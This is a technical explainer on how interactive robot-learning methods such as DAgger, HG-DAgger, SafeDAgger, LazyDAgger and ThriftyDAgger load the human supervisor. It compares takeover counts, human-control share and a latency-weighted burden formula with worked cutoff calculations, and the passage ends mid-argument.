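# Supervisor burden in interactive robot learning: how often and how long people must take over, and what short takeovers leave unlearned

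## How robots learn when a person can take control

Interactive robot learning is a group of methods for teaching a robot a task while a person stands by, ready to take control, correct the robot and hand control back. A takeover, which many papers call an intervention, is one unbroken period of human control. It rescues the attempt in progress and leaves a record of what a competent person did at a point where the robot was going wrong, which the next round of training can use. The supervisor burden is the total time the person spends steering the robot, plus the time spent taking and returning control. It depends heavily on the learning method, since some methods need a human action for every state the robot visits and others only for the stretches where the robot fails.

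### Behaviour cloning and where it breaks

In one task from Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a robot arm has to push a memory card into its slot on a computer motherboard. The state at each moment is roughly what the cameras show and where the gripper is. The robot then executes an action, here a small motion of the gripper. The policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that maps states to actions. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting pose until the card is in the slot or the attempt fails.

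The simplest way to train a policy is behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through the task several times, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy until its output in each recorded state comes close to what the person did there. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it is easy on the person, who can leave after the demonstrations.

Supervised learning assumes, however, that the cases a model encounters in use resemble those in its training data, and a robot's own actions determine what it encounters next. If the arm presses slightly too hard, the card tilts in the gripper. A careful demonstrator seldom tilts the card, so the data contain few or no examples of straightening it. The policy's output in that state is close to a guess, and a bad guess leads to a state even less like the training data. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the robot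 reaches when it acts is called covariate shift. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe the same problem for cars, where recordings of good driving cover only a small set of positions on the road and cannot include the others that an imperfect imitator reaches.

How bad can it get? Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the known worst case. Let an episode last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let the cloned policy depart from the expert's action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Write J for the expected total cost of an episode. Then

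J(cloned policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of T because mistakes compound. At each of the T steps, the robot has a chance ε of making its first mistake, after which it may be in unfamiliar situations for all the remaining steps, of which there can be nearly T. With ε at 0.001, the bound allows 10 units of extra cost over 100 steps and 40 over 200. The bound is tight, in the sense that on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

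### DAgger

Ross and his co-authors presented a remedy in 2011 called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It starts with demonstrations and a policy cloned from them. The robot runs that policy, and for every state it visits, good or bad, the expert supplies the action he or she would have taken. The algorithm adds these new pairs to the old ones, fits a new policy to all the data, and repeats the cycle. The
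final choice is the policy that does best in validation. Optionally, the expert's action can drive the robot instead of the learner's at some randomly chosen steps in the early rounds.

The robot now has labels for its own mistakes, and the bound changes to

J(DAgger policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a term that does not grow with T. The new quantity u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the episode if the expert acts from then on. The proof is short enough to sketch. Begin with an episode that the expert controls throughout, and give the steps to the learner one at a time, starting from the front. Each step given away adds at most u, and only when the learner errs, which happens with probability ε. Over T steps that makes uTε. With u at 2 and the numbers above, the growing term is 0.2 for 100 steps and 0.4 for 200.

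DAgger's advantage in this comparison depends on several assumptions. The factor u stays small only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. If one mistake ruins the whole attempt, such as dropping a card out of the arm's reach, u can be as large as T and the linear bound becomes quadratic again. The two bounds also define ε differently. For cloning, it measures error in the expert's states, while for DAgger it measures the error of the best single policy on all the states that successive learners visited, which include messy recoveries and may be harder to learn. The theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, which deep networks do not generally have, and about uT rounds of training with unlimited data in each. The result therefore explains why it helps to collect labels in the learner's own states, but it does not predict how often a particular robot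 will succeed.

There is also evidence that DAgger's advantage over plain demonstrations can disappear. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested both approaches on 100 random grid worlds with a computed, optimal supervisor. DAgger did better when the policy was a simple linear classifier, but both approaches matched the supervisor equally fast when it was a deep decision tree. Each grid was 15 by 15 squares, and the robot slipped at random 16% of the time, so demonstrations probably covered much of the grid anyway. That likely made the task easier for demonstrations than controlling a camera-guided arm, which can go wrong in far more ways.

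### From labels to takeovers

Labelling is DAgger's worse problem when the expert is a person. The expert has to name the right action for every state the robot visits, without controlling the robot. A program can do this easily, but a person has to watch a recording or move a disconnected joystick and imagine what would have happened.

Laskey and colleagues tested this in a pilot study of one task. Ten participants each taught a robot to separate one object from a cluster, once by demonstration and once by labelling the robot's attempts afterwards. With 60 trajectories, the policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time and those trained on retroactive labels 40%, a statistically significant difference. The participants' labels were highly inconsistent.

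Letting the human and the robot alternate at random does not solve this problem. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by feedback, and when only some of their commands take effect, the controls seem to lag. They then over-correct, much as pilots sometimes worsen an aircraft's oscillations by trying to correct them. Robot arms are also awkward to label. A person can label a car's movements using a steering wheel and pedals, but Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025), who built a two-armed mobile robot with 20 degrees of freedom for *RoboCopilot*, see no obvious way for a person to relabel such a machine's movements after the fact.

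Kelly and colleagues' solution, human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), gives the person sole control during a takeover. The policy drives until the person judges that the car has entered an unsafe state. The person then steers the car back to safety and returns control when satisfied. In their tests, a car had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road, both in simulation and with a real car among simulated obstacles. The driver took control by turning the steering wheel and returned it by pressing a button. The tests compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and further cloning, all starting from the same policy, which was cloned from 10,000 human action labels. Each method collected about 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds, except that HG-DAgger collected fewer than planned in the last round because the car was by then staying out of unsafe states. HG-DAgger learned more from each label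 and trained more stably than either of the other methods.

Wu and colleagues applied the scheme to manipulation. When the task was to transport industrial parts, a policy cloned from 20 demonstrations completed 58.3% of trials. A policy that learned from 10 demonstrations and 10 trajectories with takeovers completed 91.7%, and the person controlled the robot for fewer steps. The success rates in that comparison are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests about a dozen trials per condition, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

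### Who decides when control changes hands

HG-DAgger is human-gated, meaning that a person decides when a takeover starts and ends. That person has to keep watching the robot. In a robot-gated method, the system decides when to request a takeover and usually when to end it.

SafeDAgger, from Zhang and Cho, is the robot-gated method that later researchers most often contrast with their own. It uses action discrepancy, the distance between the action the robot proposes and the action the human would take in the same state. For their simulated racing car, Zhang and Cho used the squared difference between the two steering angles. The system can't measure this discrepancy while the robot is driving, because it has no human action to compare. A second network, a classifier, therefore learns from labelled examples to predict whether the discrepancy exceeds a fixed threshold. The supervisor drives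 whenever the classifier predicts that it does, and the robot drives otherwise. The classifier runs at every step, so the same test starts and ends a takeover, and the robot regains control as soon as the predicted discrepancy is no longer above the threshold. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) observe in *LazyDAgger* that this can produce very short takeovers, which their method aims to lengthen.

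Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, object to robot-gated control because people are sensitive to timing, and sporadic requests for single actions burden them more than an uninterrupted stretch at the controls. They concede that human gating reduces the need for alertness but does not remove it, so both arrangements place some burden on the person.

### What a takeover adds to the data

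In the simplest version, a takeover adds only pairs of states and human actions to the training data. HG-DAgger discards the steps where the robot drove itself, and SafeDAgger keeps only the states its classifier flagged. DAgger's guarantee assumes labels in all the states the learner visits, but these datasets lack most of those labels. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, nonetheless treat DAgger's linear bound as carrying over to takeovers, which is optimistic once the person's steering determines where the robot goes.

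The discarded steps also contain information. Spencer and colleagues treat the robot's undisturbed driving as good enough, because the expert chose not to intervene, and the moments just before a takeover as bad. RLIF goes further and turns takeovers into a penalty. The step before a takeover gets a reward of −1, every other step gets 0, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns by trial and error to collect more reward) looks for behaviour that avoids takeovers. The person therefore needs to step in at sensible moments but doesn't need to act well after that. For example, a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision still shows when something was wrong, even though the braking is a poor example of driving.

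Many of the experiments behind these methods use a scripted supervisor, a program that plays the human's part, which makes them inexpensive and repeatable. Zhang and Cho used a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's true state. Hoque and colleagues used an agent trained by reinforcement learning in their simulated locomotion tasks. In simulation, Wu and colleagues used a previously trained policy. It could not judge when to step in, so they had it take over wherever its action differed from the learner's by more than a set amount. A scripted supervisor never tires, spends no time walking over to the robot, and does not lose track of what the robot was doing. These experiments can therefore count supervisor actions and changes of control, but they cannot measure the time, effort and attention that either would demand of a person.

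### Current use

Takeovers have since been used beyond imitation learning. HIL-SERL, a system by Luo, Xu and colleagues, uses them in reinforcement learning on real robots. It keeps two stores of experience. The first starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the second holds experience from practice. Steps under human control are added to both stores, while the robot's own steps are added only to the second. Each training batch draws equally from the two. The operator takes over often at first and less as the policy improves. On the memory card task, HIL-SERL reached 100% success after an hour and a half of training, while behaviour cloning with a comparable amount of human data reached 29%.

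Researchers also use human corrections to fine-tune vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained such a model to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Their method marks each action as good or bad according to whether it brought the task closer to completion than expected, except that it marks every human correction as good without checking. It can also keep the robot's own actions as training data. Successes per hour more than doubled on some of the hardest tasks, but this gain came from autonomous practice and corrections together, so it cannot all be credited to takeovers. The team sees takeovers mainly as a way to fix large mistakes, and reports that they disrupt the task and that even experts do them inconsistently.

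Work from 2026 is similarly cautious. In *DexHiL*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled the corrective segments more heavily when training an arm with a dexterous hand, and report success rates 25% higher on average than fine-tuning on offline data alone. For humanoid robots, which are much harder to steer, *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers as often hesitant or wrong, and uses a learned estimate of progress to extract a better policy from data of mixed quality. *BEE* (2026) describes human corrections as valuable but scarce, and models each one as an adjustment to what the robot had proposed.

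*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much human control such training still takes. Over five real manipulation tasks, HIL-SERL had an average human intervention rate of 54%. A system that learned to call on automated corrections instead reduced the rate to 0.77% and succeeded somewhat more often. A human override remained as a safety backstop, so the lower rate does not mean that the robot could train unsupervised.

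## Counting takeovers and measuring their length

Researchers use at least seven measures of human involvement, and each leaves something out. For example, readers can't work out how many times the person took over, or how long each takeover lasted, from the 54% intervention rate for HIL-SERL in the comparison above.

In an invented example, two sessions each consist of ten episodes and 1,000 actions, with one action every half second. The person supplies 200 of the actions in each session, but takes over 5 times in session A and 50 times in session B. Each change of control takes three seconds, during which the robot stands still.

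| Measure | How to calculate it | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers per episode | takeovers ÷ episodes | 0.5 | 5 |
| Control switches per episode | changes of control in either direction ÷ episodes | 1 | 10 |
| Human actions per episode | human actions ÷ episodes | 20 | 20 |
| Mean takeover length | human actions ÷ takeovers | 40 actions | 4 actions |
| Human-control share | human actions ÷ all actions | 20% | 20% |
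| Seconds of human control | human actions × seconds per action | 100 s | 100 s |
| Operator hours, including waiting | all the time the person must be available | 530 s (0.15 h) | 800 s (0.22 h) |

The two sessions have the same number of human actions, share of human control and seconds of human control, but the person in session B has to take over ten times as often. Mean takeover length differs between the sessions, but it doesn't show how much individual takeovers vary. For example, nine takeovers of 2 actions and one of 82 have a mean length of 10 actions.

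The number of takeovers per episode also depends on how long an episode is. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) trained robots on eight tasks, from hanging up a mug (about 23 seconds) to preparing breakfast bowls (close to two minutes). One takeover per episode is a much heavier demand when hanging up a mug than when preparing breakfast bowls. Three valid measures of burden fell over four rounds of correction and retraining: takeovers per episode by 63.4%, human-control share by 69.5%, and seconds of human control per episode by 72.0%. The seconds fell further than the count because takeovers also became shorter, by roughly a quarter if the averages behave like a single task.

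### What counts as one takeover

Hoque and colleagues counted control switches in both directions when they tested LazyDAgger, so a completed takeover added two. Their group's next method, *ThriftyDAgger*, is robot-gated and requests help when the state is unfamiliar or the robot seems likely to fail. For this method, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) counted only switches from the robot to the human. The definition of switching latency matches the count in each case, covering one switch for LazyDAgger and both switches of a takeover for ThriftyDAgger. Combining the count from one with the latency from the other makes the estimated switching time twice or half what it should be.

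Halving the number of switches can undercount takeovers. In LazyDAgger's fabric-folding test, ten trials produced 53 switches under SafeDAgger's rule and 21 under LazyDAgger's, which Hoque and colleagues convert to 2.65 and 1.05 takeovers per trial. If every trial began under robot control, these odd totals mean that at least one trial under each rule ended with the person still in control, so there were at least 27 and 11 takeovers.

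The error is small there, but it can be large in other schemes. In *MoE-DAgger* (Heo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the person who takes over finishes the attempt and never hands control back to the robot during the episode. Each takeover therefore adds only one switch, so halving the number of switches would miss half the takeovers.

Ai and colleagues leave out takeovers of fewer than 15 frames, or half a second at 30 frames per second, when they calculate the three declines above. Their operators take control by touching a handle. To prevent accidental hand-backs, the software keeps the human in control after they let go, for 0.5 seconds on the fixed arm and 0.3 seconds on the mobile robot. Even a momentary touch on the fixed arm therefore lasts about 15 frames, so the filter should remove almost nothing there, while on the mobile robot it removes touches shorter than about 0.2 seconds. The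 delay also lengthens each recorded takeover by up to half a second. This probably doesn't change their conclusions, since their operators decide when to step in. But with a robot-gated method that hands control back after one or two frames, the same filter could remove most of the takeovers.

### Which episodes enter the average

For ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues averaged takeovers and actions over successful episodes only, because failed episodes often run until the time limit and a weak policy would appear to need more actions merely because its episodes last longer. This is a real problem, but excluding failed episodes also leaves out the time people spent on them.

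Their supplement also gives totals for every episode, so readers can check how much the choice matters. The table below uses a simulated task in which an arm must stack one cube on another. Each method trained for 10,000 steps, and success here means success with human help. The last two columns are calculated from the totals.

| Method | Successful episodes / all episodes | Takeovers per successful episode | Takeovers per episode, failures included | All takeovers ÷ successes |
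|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 27 / 68 | 5.00 | 8.4 | 21.3 |
| LazyDAgger | 36 / 75 | 1.81 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 / 125 | 1.62 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 111 / 120 | 1.33 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Including failed episodes hardly changes the average number of takeovers for HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger, which seldom failed. It greatly raises the average for SafeDAgger and greatly lowers it for LazyDAgger. SafeDAgger's failed episodes averaged nearly 11 takeovers, about twice as many as its successful ones. LazyDAgger's failed episodes averaged about half a takeover, probably because the robot often failed without requesting help. SafeDAgger needed 2.8 times as many takeovers as LazyDAgger in successful episodes, and more than seven times as many over all episodes.

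Including the failures is only a partial fix, because the result then depends on the time limit the researchers set. When the goal of the session is to complete the task, dividing all takeovers by the number of successes is more informative, because the takeovers per success then include the human help given during failed attempts.

Including demonstrations in the count can similarly make the difference between two methods look smaller. In another task from the same supplement, placing a ring over a peg, SafeDAgger used 4,227 human actions in total and LazyDAgger used 3,683, or 13% fewer. Both totals include the same 2,687 actions from demonstrations recorded before the robot began to practise. Without them, the totals are 1,540 and 996, and LazyDAgger used 35% fewer. Demonstrations take human time and belong in the total human effort of training, but they should also be reported separately.

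### When the human-control share doubles

The fabric-folding test is a hard case for human-control share. With SafeDAgger's rule, the person performed 34 actions over the ten trials and the robot 108. With LazyDAgger's, the person performed 43 and the robot 47. The shares are

34 ÷ (34 + 108) = 24% and 43 ÷ (43 + 47) = 48%.

The person's share of actions doubled, mostly because the robot performed fewer actions. The person performed only about a quarter more, and if the robot had still performed 108, the share would have risen to just 28%. A trial stopped when the robot had folded the fabric or after 15 actions by the robot and person combined. Five of the ten trials with SafeDAgger's rule reached that limit, but none of the LazyDAgger trials did. Hoque and colleagues cite these earlier finishes as one reason for the higher share, along with LazyDAgger's stricter hand-back rule.

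It is hard to argue that LazyDAgger's rule was twice as burdensome for the person, because the nine extra human actions came with 32 fewer control switches and eight successes instead of two. Human actions per success fell from 17 to about 5. The human-control share does correctly show that the robot did less of the work in a typical trial. But a robot could also lower that share by wandering for longer before it fails, which would not be an improvement.

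There are also two ways to average the share, and Ai and colleagues use both. For their eight tasks, they average the episodes' shares, which gives short and long episodes equal weight. For a smaller study of three operators, they divide the total human frames by the total frames, so long episodes count for more. If a person controls 50 of the 100 frames in one episode and 90 of the 900 frames in another, the first method gives 30% and the second gives 14%.

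The figures in the operator study are also cumulative, so the figure for round three includes rounds one and two. One operator's share fell from 34.6% after the first round to 19.9% after the third. If the rounds were equally long, that operator averaged about 12.6% over the second and third rounds. The cumulative figure therefore understates how far the share had fallen.

### Seconds, retries and waiting

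The time an action takes varies. In the fabric test, one action was a complete pick-and-pull movement, which the person specified by clicking on an image. In MoE-DAgger's recordings, one frame is a twentieth of a second of steering. Forty-three fabric actions could easily take minutes, while forty-three frames of steering take about two seconds. In ThriftyDAgger's ring-and-peg task, the simulation paused until the person pressed a key, so a long hesitation and an instant response both counted as one action.

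In a user study with that task, Hoque and colleagues also recorded clock time. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots with four different methods. Participants performed fewer actions on average with HG-DAgger than with SafeDAgger (198 versus 234), but they spent longer steering (533 seconds versus 448). Some of the extra time may be due to the software, because HG-DAgger's display of all three robots took longer to compute.

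Counting seconds of human control still leaves out time spent waiting. The HG-DAgger sessions lasted 793 seconds and the ThriftyDAgger sessions 626, and participants were not steering for about 260 seconds of each. HG-DAgger participants had to watch the robots during that time, while ThriftyDAgger participants played a card-matching game until a chime called them back. Excluding the waiting time is reasonable if people can use it for something else, but for HG-DAgger it understates the time the job required. Whether time on call should count in full is a matter of judgement that depends on what else the person can realistically get done.

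Heo and colleagues gave each interactive method the same number of seconds of human control, to within 5%, and compared the resulting policies. Their robot arm pushed a cube along a lower shelf in one task and an upper shelf in the other. MoE-DAgger's corrections came to 2,251 retained frames for the lower shelf and 2,551 for the upper. At 20 frames per second, that is 112.55 and 127.55 seconds of human control. With 15 accepted corrections per task, the average correction lasted about 7.5 seconds on the lower shelf and 8.5 on the upper.

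These totals cover only the corrections the team kept for training. The team logged rejected attempts and retries but left them out of the matched budget. The budget also excludes labelling each recording by phase and any time the operator was present but not being recorded. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that it measures active control, not the operator's total workload. Leaving out failed corrections could skew the comparison, because a method that requests help in awkward positions might cause more of them and still appear to take the same amount of operator time as its rivals.

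The time spent on rejected attempts could exceed the reported time. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (Yan, Gongye and colleagues, 2026), an operator steered a robot to fit a disk over a pole with 2 millimetres to spare, and succeeded only about 40% of the time at the default control setting. At that rate, each success would take two and a half attempts on average. If all attempts took equally long, the retained seconds would be 40% of the time spent steering. However, this was a different robot and a harder task, and a finer control setting helped considerably.

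Yan and colleagues report operator burden as total collection time. Recording 25 extra demonstrations of a cube-sorting task took 1,233 seconds, while collecting 25 corrective trajectories with their system took 253 seconds. Without a count of takeovers, however, readers cannot tell how often the operator had to step in or estimate how long the session would take where changing control is slow.

Operator hours are the measure closest to what an employer would pay for, but researchers rarely report them. Ai and colleagues say their operators supervised throughout, and report that total operator time has not yet been measured. Their four household tasks with the mobile robot averaged about 83 seconds per attempt, so a round of 25 attempts at one task would occupy an operator for about 35 minutes even if the robot needed no help. Resetting the scene between attempts would add to that. Operator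 hours may therefore have fallen much less than seconds of human control, which fell 72%.

### What a study should report

For its burden to be comparable with another's, a study should publish totals over every episode, including the failures. The following are enough to calculate all seven measures in the first table:

- the number of episodes, the number of successes, and the conditions that end an episode
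- the number of takeovers, how many of them ended without a hand-back, and the shortest takeover that counts
- human actions and robot actions as separate totals, and how long one action lasts
- seconds of human control, including rejected attempts and retries, with demonstrations listed separately
- the total time the person had to be available, with the time spent changing control and the time free for other work shown separately

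## Combining switches and human actions into one cost

One method may need fewer takeovers while another needs fewer human actions, and neither count settles which takes less of the supervisor's time. For LazyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues converted both counts into time and added them. Their formula for supervisor burden, B, is

B = L·C + D,

where C is the expected number of control switches in an episode, in either direction, and D is the expected number of human actions. L is the switching latency, or the time one switch takes, with the duration of one human action as the unit. It includes stopping other work, getting hold of the controls and finding out what the robot is doing.

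In the two invented sessions above, a switch takes three seconds and an action takes half a second, so L is 6. Session A has 1 switch and 20 human actions per episode, so its burden is 6 × 1 + 20 = 26 actions, or 13 seconds. Session B has 10 switches and also 20 human actions per episode, so its burden is 80 actions, or 40 seconds.

Hoque and colleagues give a similar example without fixing the value of L. A person who takes control ten times for two actions each makes 20 switches, which takes 20L + 20 units of time in total. Taking control twice for ten actions each requires 4 switches and takes 4L + 20. If switching is instantaneous, both patterns take 20 units. At L = 1 they take 40 and 24, and at L = 10 they take 220 and 60. The gap grows with L, but the first pattern never takes more than five times as long as the second, because it has five times as many switches.

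### Counting by takeover

For ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues wrote the formula as B = C(L + I). It looks different because C now counts takeovers and L covers both switches in each takeover. The term I is the expected number of human actions per takeover.

To convert one into the other, let N be the number of takeovers and keep L for the latency of a single switch. There are 2N switches and N·I human actions, so the first formula gives

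B = L·2N + N·I = N(2L + I),

which is ThriftyDAgger's formula with 2L as the round-trip latency. For ten takeovers of two actions with L = 10, both versions give 220.

The two versions give the same result only if every takeover ends with a hand-back. When an episode ends with the person still in control, the first version includes one switch for that takeover and the second includes two. The second is probably more accurate for someone who has other work to return to.

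The average number of actions per takeover, I, also has to be the total number of human actions divided by the total number of takeovers. Suppose one episode has a single takeover of 20 actions and another has four takeovers of 5 actions each. Then I is 40 ÷ 5 = 8, and multiplying it by the average of 2.5 takeovers per episode gives the correct 20 actions per episode. Averaging the two episodes' own means would instead give 12.5 actions per takeover and about 31 actions per episode, which is over 50% too many.

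### A limit on burden

Hoque and colleagues define the goal of an interactive learning method as minimising the imitation error J subject to B ≤ Γ. J is the action discrepancy between robot and human, summed over the states the robot visits, and Γ is the most burden the supervisor will accept for the task. If Γ is 60 actions per episode, the pattern of ten short takeovers is acceptable only if L is at most 2, while the pattern of two long ones is acceptable up to L = 10.

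Neither method solves this problem directly. Hoque and colleagues say that optimising under such a limit is difficult, so with ThriftyDAgger the supervisor sets a target rate of requests instead. In the ring-and-peg task, the target was 1% of steps. This limits the number of takeovers but not their length. It comes close to limiting B as well when switches are slow, but when they are quick the robot can meet its target and still use a lot of human time. In successful training episodes on that task, ThriftyDAgger needed an average of 43.6 human actions and SafeDAgger needed 19.8, although SafeDAgger had more than four times as many takeovers.

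Another option is to count human time as a cost. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) adds three costs at each step: the cost of what happens in the task, a cost for whoever is in control, and a cost for any switch. Its algorithm looks for the switching policy with the lowest expected total. This requires someone to decide how many minutes of the driver's attention are as costly as a collision, whereas a burden limit only requires the supervisor to know how much time is available. The two approaches are closely related, though. If the control and switching costs are proportional to human time, the policy with the lowest total also has the lowest task cost among all policies that use no more human time than it does.

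### The cutoff latency

Suppose one method uses many short takeovers and a rival uses fewer but longer ones. Write C₁ and D₁ for the switches and human actions of the first, and C₂ and D₂ for those of the second. The second costs less human time when

L·C₂ + D₂ < L·C₁ + D₁, or L > (D₂ − D₁) ÷ (C₁ − C₂).

The right-hand side is the cutoff latency L*, the extra human actions divided by the switches saved. If one method needs fewer switches and fewer human actions than the other, its burden is lower at any latency, and Hoque and colleagues set L* to zero. If a method saves no switches and needs more human actions, its burden is never lower, so there is no cutoff.

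The totals given earlier for the physical fabric test allow a check. Dividing LazyDAgger's extra human actions by the switches it saved gives

(43 − 34) ÷ (53 − 21) = 9 ÷ 32 = 0.28,

which matches the published value. LazyDAgger's rule therefore saves human time if a switch takes more than about a quarter as long as one pick-and-pull movement. Ten trials is a small sample, but one extra human action in every LazyDAgger trial would only raise the cutoff to 0.59.

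| Task | Supervisor | Cutoff for LazyDAgger against SafeDAgger, in actions per switch |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (simulated running) | scripted | 0.0 |
| Walker2D (simulated walking, two legs) | scripted | 4.3 |
| Ant (simulated walking, four legs) | scripted | 7.6 |
| Fabric smoothing (simulated) | scripted | 1.5 |
| Fabric folding (physical robot) | human | 0.28 |

A low cutoff means that longer takeovers reduce the total burden even when switching is quick, but the cutoff doesn't measure what the human time achieved. It is highest for Ant because SafeDAgger requested far fewer human actions there, but its policy also performed worse than LazyDAgger's. In the physical fabric test, by contrast, LazyDAgger's rule needed both fewer switches and fewer human actions per success, so its burden per success is lower at any latency.

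### Cutoffs for ThriftyDAgger

Hoque and colleagues don't report cutoffs for ThriftyDAgger, but the averages for the ring-and-peg task are enough to calculate them. In successful training episodes, SafeDAgger averaged 3.89 takeovers and 19.8 human actions, LazyDAgger 1.46 and 13.2, and ThriftyDAgger 0.88 and 43.6. ThriftyDAgger's cutoffs are therefore

(43.6 − 19.8) ÷ (3.89 − 0.88) = 7.9 against SafeDAgger, and

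(43.6 − 13.2) ÷ (1.46 − 0.88) = 52 against LazyDAgger.

These figures are in actions per round trip because they are based on counts of takeovers. Halving them gives about 4 and 26, which can be compared with the previous table.

The second figure is much less certain than the first because it depends on a saving of only 0.58 takeovers per episode. If the spreads published with these averages are standard deviations across episodes, sampling error in that saving alone could put the cutoff anywhere from about 30 to about 200. The cutoff also depends on which episodes are counted. The following cutoffs all come from the same 10,000-step training runs, with demonstrations left out.

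| Basis for the calculation | Against SafeDAgger | Against LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Average successful episode | 7.9 | 52 |
| Average episode, failures included | 7.6 | 135 |
| All human time ÷ successes | 3.9 | 25 |
| Whole training run | 10.5 | no cutoff |

The last cell has no cutoff because, over the whole run, ThriftyDAgger saved no switches (84 takeovers to LazyDAgger's 82) and used about four times as many human actions. It compares better per success because it completed the task 76 times to LazyDAgger's 37. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that researchers state the denominator of any intervention rate and count failed attempts in the cost per success. Cutoffs also need a stated denominator and should account for failed attempts.

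### At a console and on foot

In the user study with the same task, participants took about two seconds per action with the three robot-gated methods. At that pace, the cutoffs of 7.9 and 52 actions for the average successful episode correspond to round trips of about 16 seconds against SafeDAgger and 105 seconds against LazyDAgger.

Suppose two hypothetical operators work at this pace. One sits at a console and loses 10 seconds per takeover switching between screens. The other loses two minutes per takeover walking to the robot and back. Their round-trip latencies are 5 and 60 actions, and the human time per successful episode is as follows.

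| Method | Operator at a console | Operator who walks |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 79 seconds | 8.4 minutes |
| LazyDAgger | 41 seconds | 3.4 minutes |
| ThriftyDAgger | 96 seconds | 3.2 minutes |

ThriftyDAgger takes the most time from an operator at the console because its takeovers are long. SafeDAgger is a poor choice for an operator who walks, but the other two methods differ by only about nine seconds, so time alone gives that operator little reason to prefer either. The case for ThriftyDAgger over LazyDAgger therefore depends on how well the robot learns.

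A cutoff measured in actions does not transfer from one robot to another. In the ring-and-peg task, each action combined ten simulator steps. If every simulator step had counted as an action, the cutoff against SafeDAgger would have been 79 instead of 7.9, but it would still have equaled 16 seconds. Researchers who publish a cutoff should therefore also give it in seconds.

### When switches and actions vary in cost

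The formula uses a single latency for all switches. If latency varies, using the average still gives the right total, but comparisons between methods will be wrong if their averages differ, which seems likely. When a robot asks for help again two seconds after a hand-back, the person is still beside it and does not have to walk over. The formula therefore overstates the burden of takeovers that come in quick succession, as SafeDAgger's often do. But someone who has not dealt with the robot for an hour may need longer to understand the situation.

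Going by the fabric counts, if each of SafeDAgger's switches takes as long as two actions, LazyDAgger's rule takes less of the supervisor's time overall until its own switches each take longer than 4.6 actions. Its switches can be more than twice as slow because it makes so few of them.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, let the cost of a takeover vary with the state of the system to represent cognitive load, attention switching or the risk of the transition. In their model, an attempt to override the machine takes effect only with probability p, but the person incurs the switching cost h either way. If human control would save a future cost V, an attempt is worthwhile when p·V exceeds h, or equivalently when V exceeds h ÷ p. At p = 0.5, human control has to save more than twice the switching cost. They tested the model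 on altitude control for a drone and left calibrating p to real operators for later work. The paper shows how to include a variable switching cost but gives no evidence of how large that cost is for people.

Human actions also vary in how long they take. In the user study, steering time works out at about 2.7 seconds per action with HG-DAgger and about 2 with the other methods. Clearing up after a failure can take much longer. In *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022), where people assist a large group of robots, restarting a robot that has fallen over or dropped its object takes a set number of steps, while any other human action takes one. *Fleet-DAgger* measures the reward the robots collect per unit of time people spend helping. This measure has no separate term for switching, but the algorithms enforce a minimum takeover length to prevent control from passing rapidly between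 human and robot.

*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2023) similarly counts the time a person spends recovering the robot from failures as well as the time spent steering it. LazyDAgger's formula leaves out recovery unless it counts as a takeover, so it favours methods that fail without asking for help. Such a failure adds no human actions or switches when it happens, but a person still has to deal with the result, such as by picking up a dropped object.

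Even when two actions take equally long, one may be far more useful. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The human's choice had a higher computed value estimate than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. D counts the other corrections in full, which is right for a measure of time but means that a low burden doesn't show the time was well spent.

### Robots that cannot wait

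Hoque and colleagues assume that the robot can pause while control changes hands. This is reasonable for fabric, which stays where it is, and for the ring-and-peg simulation, which paused for the person. It is less reasonable for the walking tasks, because a simulated Walker2D can freeze in mid-stride but a real two-legged robot would fall over. The Walker2D cutoff of 4.3 actions therefore describes a choice that the operator of a real robot might not have.

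If the robot can't pause, latency affects safety as well as time. Suppose a vehicle will leave the road in three seconds and the person needs five seconds to take control. The takeover will fail, however little it adds to B. The system has to request help at least five seconds ahead, so it must predict trouble earlier and will probably raise more false alarms. Otherwise someone has to be watching already, and the formula doesn't include the time spent watching.

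### The missing cost of watching

Human-gated methods benefit most from this omission. In successful training episodes on the ring-and-peg task, HG-DAgger averaged 1.49 takeovers and 20.3 human actions. The supervisor is already watching and has the controls within reach, so the switching latency should be small. With L at zero, the burden is 20.3 actions per episode, less than half of ThriftyDAgger's 43.6. But the supervisor also had to watch the robot perform an average of 97.1 actions per episode, so the formula includes only 17% of the steps that needed the person's attention.

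One repair is to add a third term:

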